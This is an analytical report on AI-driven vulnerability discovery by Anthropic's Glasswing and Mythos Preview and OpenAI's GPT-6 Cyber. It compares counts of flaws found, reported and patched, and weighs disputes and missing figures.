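The table shows the largest published results by stage, from candidate vulnerability to installed patch. When members searched their own software, they had no outside maintainer to notify.

| Work | Who did it | Candidates | Validated | Reported to maintainers | Patches released | Patches installed |
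|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing members' searches, April to July | Outside users | No figure | At least 129,000 | Often not needed | No figure | No figure |
| Cloudflare with Mythos Preview, by May | Outside user | No figure | 2,000 | Not needed | No figure | No figure |
| Firefox with Mythos Preview, by May | Outside user (Mozilla) | No figure | 271 | Not needed | 271 | No figure |
| Open-source scans, by November 2 | Anthropic and firms it hired | 37,966 | 6,009 | 5,087 | 629 | No figure |
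| Firefox with GPT-6 Cyber, by November | OpenAI's staff | No figure | 81 | 81 | Some, no total | No figure |
| Linux with GPT-6 Cyber, by November | OpenAI's staff | No figure | 1,724 reproduced, 948 of them exploited | 304 | No figure | No figure |
| Patch the Planet, by early December | OpenAI, Trail of Bits and maintainers | No figure | No figure | No figure | 458 accepted by maintainers | No figure |

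The last column is empty because the companies have published no installation figures. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. Flaws in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, are especially hard to eliminate because each device maker has to include the fixed version in its own update. Mythos Preview built an exploit for one such flaw that would have let an attacker run a perfect copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed that flaw.

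### What Glasswing members found

Anthropic reported that Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by May 22. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

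In October, Anthropic raised the total to at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, found between April and July. Its own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. Claims Journal reported that more than 33,000 of the flaws were rated high or critical. That is about a quarter of the total, although some of the others may not have been rated yet.

The figure of 129,000 flaws comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which would mean roughly 645,000 flaws or more. That estimate would be too high if the partners who answered were also the heaviest users of the model. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the survey's questions or how many partners replied.

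Outsiders can check little of this against the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Worldwide, 93,450 CVE records were published between January and early November 2026, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Glasswing's partners report finding more flaws than that in four months, so a large share of those flaws can't have CVE numbers. Many were probably in internal software or online services, where the owner can fix a flaw without telling anyone. Partners may also count minor weaknesses that would never get a public record.

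Public vulnerability disclosures show some effect. In *Disclosed CVEs*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson (2026) found that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Vendors usually publish a CVE for their own product when they have a fix, so this is reasonable evidence that they were fixing a larger number of serious flaws. It is also consistent with Anthropic's report in May that a release from Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times as many patches as usual. But other strong models were available by June, and companies had put more people on the problem, so Mythos may account for only part of the rise.

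Reports from individual users cover less but are easier to interpret. Chainguard, which supplies secured open-source software, ran Mythos on one project for six hours and confirmed more than a dozen flaws, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Most were extremely serious because they would have let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

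Counts of flaws also leave out other kinds of security work. A bank taking part in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

### Anthropic's own open-source scans

Anthropic's staff also use the restricted models to scan open-source projects. These results are the easiest to follow because Anthropic publishes a dashboard with totals for nearly every stage. The dashboard covers all of the company's Claude models, so it includes findings from models other than Mythos.

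| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The May figures for reports, projects and patches come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

The share patched has doubled, but the backlog has grown. Between the two dates, the models added about 91 candidates a day, while the number reported rose by 21 a day and the number patched by about three. VulnCheck estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its backlog. At the average pace since May, reporting the candidates left in November would take more than four years, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic won't need to report them all, because some are false positives or duplicates.

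Maintainers are only one cause of the delay. By November, security firms hired by Anthropic had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after such a review. Another 3,225 had gone out without an independent check. Up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws were still waiting to be reported, though some had turned out to be known already. Anthropic attributes the backlog to limited capacity.

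Some maintainers were also overloaded, and several asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average at that point, but that average excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

Many of the reports in the November total were also less than 90 days old, and maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Older reports are a fairer test, but even if all 629 known patches had fixed flaws from the 1,596 reported by May 22, only 39% of those flaws would have been patched after more than five months. The real share could be a little higher, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals and may not know about every fix.

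### The dispute over Anthropic's figures

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, has followed these numbers since April. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the first large update to the disclosure ledger, a public list with one entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. By November, Garrity had concluded that Glasswing was burdening maintainers for little benefit, largely because the ledger marked 217 of 37,966 candidate flaws as fixed.

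That comparison is too harsh, because maintainers had received only 5,087 reports and couldn't fix flaws they hadn't heard about. The ledger's count of 217 also seems to miss many fixes. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches for the same date, and Garrity's own count of published CVEs that credit Anthropic is 442. The most likely explanation is that the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only when Anthropic can publish the details, while the dashboard includes patches as soon as Anthropic learns of them.

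Anthropic marks an entry in the ledger as a duplicate if the flaw matches another of the company's own findings, and as withdrawn if somebody outside the company already knew of the flaw. Duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, and VulnCheck's Garrity also misread this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first. There were 419 withdrawn entries in total.

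According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic said in early October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. A month later the figure was 3,225, mainly because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates. Maintainers had already received many of those duplicates, so some projects must have spent time reading about the same bug twice.

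More seriously, VulnCheck's critique judges Glasswing by Anthropic's own scans. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits fixes that Microsoft or Cisco make quietly in their own products. The German site checked VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard and found part of the criticism justified.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, objected that Anthropic expects people to take its results on trust. After the May report, he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that something about the data seemed "fishy". The ledger partly addresses the objection about trust. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code computed from the full description, and releases the description later. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the description, but this method can't show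 that a flaw is real or serious.

### Severity and false reports

The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but that rate shouldn't be applied to all 37,966, because Anthropic sends the firms the flaws that look most serious first. The 94.2% also includes flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those in code that an attacker can't normally reach.

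Claude also tends to overrate severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model considered high or critical.

| Reviewers' verdict | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28% |
| Not a real vulnerability | 165 | 9% |

Nearly two in five of the model's most serious ratings were too high or simply wrong. In June, VulnCheck criticized Anthropic for not publishing the measures behind the scores. Without those measures, it is hard to tell why Claude's ratings run high. The 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners reported in May came from a different process, and outsiders can't tell who rated them.

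Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, had a much worse experience than one would expect from the 94.2% figure. He had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of the 34 that were public, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and not yet decided on nine, according to VulnCheck.

Curl may be an extreme case, because many people have already searched its code, leaving fewer serious flaws to find, and because reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner get less human review than others. It still shows why that review matters. If rejecting a false report takes an hour, the 19 that curl rejected took about half a working week.

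### Three searches of Firefox

Firefox is the best public case for comparing models because Anthropic, Mozilla and OpenAI have all searched it for vulnerabilities, and Mozilla judged many of the results.

Anthropic's staff began with Claude Opus 4.6, which was publicly available. Three of them confirmed the first Firefox bug before reporting it, and by the time they had finished, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Anthropic says Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything without checking each one. Claude could rarely turn these bugs into attacks. According to Anthropic, the few exploits it wrote worked only in a test version without the browser's sandbox, and finding a bug cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one.

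Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Anthropic says this was over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148, which implies fewer than about 27. The browser was nearly the same both times, but the newer model may not explain the whole difference. The searches may have differed in length, cost and method, and people who had already worked through one batch of bugs had probably become better at running the next search.

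OpenAI's staff searched Firefox again with GPT-6 Cyber and found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. They also showed that 30 known problems were worse than previously thought. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) stresses that all these figures come from OpenAI. But Mozilla rated the 81 flaws itself and soon began releasing fixes, so this result is better supported than most of OpenAI's other claims about the model.

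Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities only months before a stronger model found these 81 flaws, dozens of them serious. Some may have been in newer code, but the search with Mythos Preview had missed the rest, and an attacker with a model as good as GPT-6 Cyber could have found them too.

### OpenAI's results on Linux and other software

In OpenAI's largest published result, its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to reproduce 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and write working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same setup. InternetUA reported that they sent Linux developers 304 critical results with suggested fixes.

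These numbers mostly measure what the model can do. The 948 exploits make computers safer only once someone fixes the flaws they use. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many of the 304 results led to a patch.

GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models also helped show that attackers could remotely run code on affected systems by exploiting a critical flaw in Brotli, a compression library that Node.js and many other programs use.

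In June, OpenAI published a more varied set of findings with Patch the Planet. Anti-Abuse lists 34 vulnerabilities in the FreeBSD operating system, 24 exploits that gave a user extra rights on Linux, ten exploitable flaws in Apple's Safari and a 23-year-old bug in OpenBSD. OpenAI and its partners produced these results, so they don't show what an ordinary Daybreak member would find. A hospital's security team would have the same models but usually much less time and expertise.

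### How much the restricted models added

The published counts of flaws have no comparison group. Glasswing's partners got a stronger model, free credits, help from Anthropic and a strong reason to search their code thoroughly, all at once. Some of the flaws would have turned up in any search that intensive. In a fairer test, similar teams would search the same software with the same budget, and only half of them would have the restricted-access model.

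Publicly available models can find and patch many vulnerabilities. In the first three weeks after Claude Security's release, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100. That is over three times as many patches as Anthropic's open-source scans had led to by November, although companies can fix their own code much faster than volunteers can respond to outside reports. Anthropic acknowledges that public models already find large numbers of flaws but argues that Mythos Preview is better at finding and exploiting the most sophisticated ones. Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos finds more flaws than other models.

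Different developers' models also find some of the same flaws, so adding the companies' totals would count those flaws twice. For example, two flaws (CVE-2026-4890 and CVE-2026-4892) in dnsmasq, a small program that many home routers use, appear both in Anti-Abuse's list of OpenAI's findings and in Anthropic's list of its own findings.

This overlap weakens the case that any one restricted model is essential, but it helps defenders. If models tend to find the same flaws, fixing those found by one also blocks attackers who use another. Without the overlap, attackers could still find many open flaws after defenders had fixed everything their own model reported.

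### From fixed flaws to safer systems

Fixing a large number of flaws may reduce risk only a little. Suppose a piece of software has 500 serious flaws, defenders fix 100 of them, and an attacker finds five of the original 500 at random. The chance that at least one of the five still works is over 99.9%. If defenders fix 400, the chance is still 67%. Fixes reduce the risk much more if both sides tend to find the same flaws, or if an attack requires several flaws in sequence, because fixing any one of them then stops the attack.

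Evidence from real attacks is scarce. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers. One of the two was in Ghost, a publishing platform for websites, and let anyone read a site's database without logging in. The low number could also mean that private reporting worked, since its purpose is to fix flaws before attackers learn of them. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often attackers exploit similar flaws reported by other researchers.

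On October 8, six months after Glasswing's launch, Anthropic wrote that partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It didn't quantify the reduction so far or say what would be sufficient. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that outside experts agree that repair is the slow part.

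The months after a flaw is discovered can be more dangerous than the months before. Anthropic warned in May that models were finding flaws faster than people were patching them, which leaves attackers with similar models more time to exploit the flaws.

### Figures the companies have not published

Several missing figures would be easy for the companies to collect. Anthropic could ask Glasswing's partners how many of the 129,000 flaws they have fixed and how many they already knew about. OpenAI could publish the numbers of approved and active users in each Daybreak tier. Both companies could report how many applicants they reject, how long applicants wait and how often their classifiers wrongly block permitted work.

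Neither company seems to have published a misuse rate for approved users either. Both monitor these accounts, so they presumably know how many they have investigated and how many they have closed. Even a rough figure would help show whether vetting works. For example, removing 50 of a program's 10,000 members for attacking other people's systems would suggest much weaker entry checks than removing two. The figure would miss any misuse that monitoring didn't catch, and a developer that looked harder for misuse would appear to have more of it.
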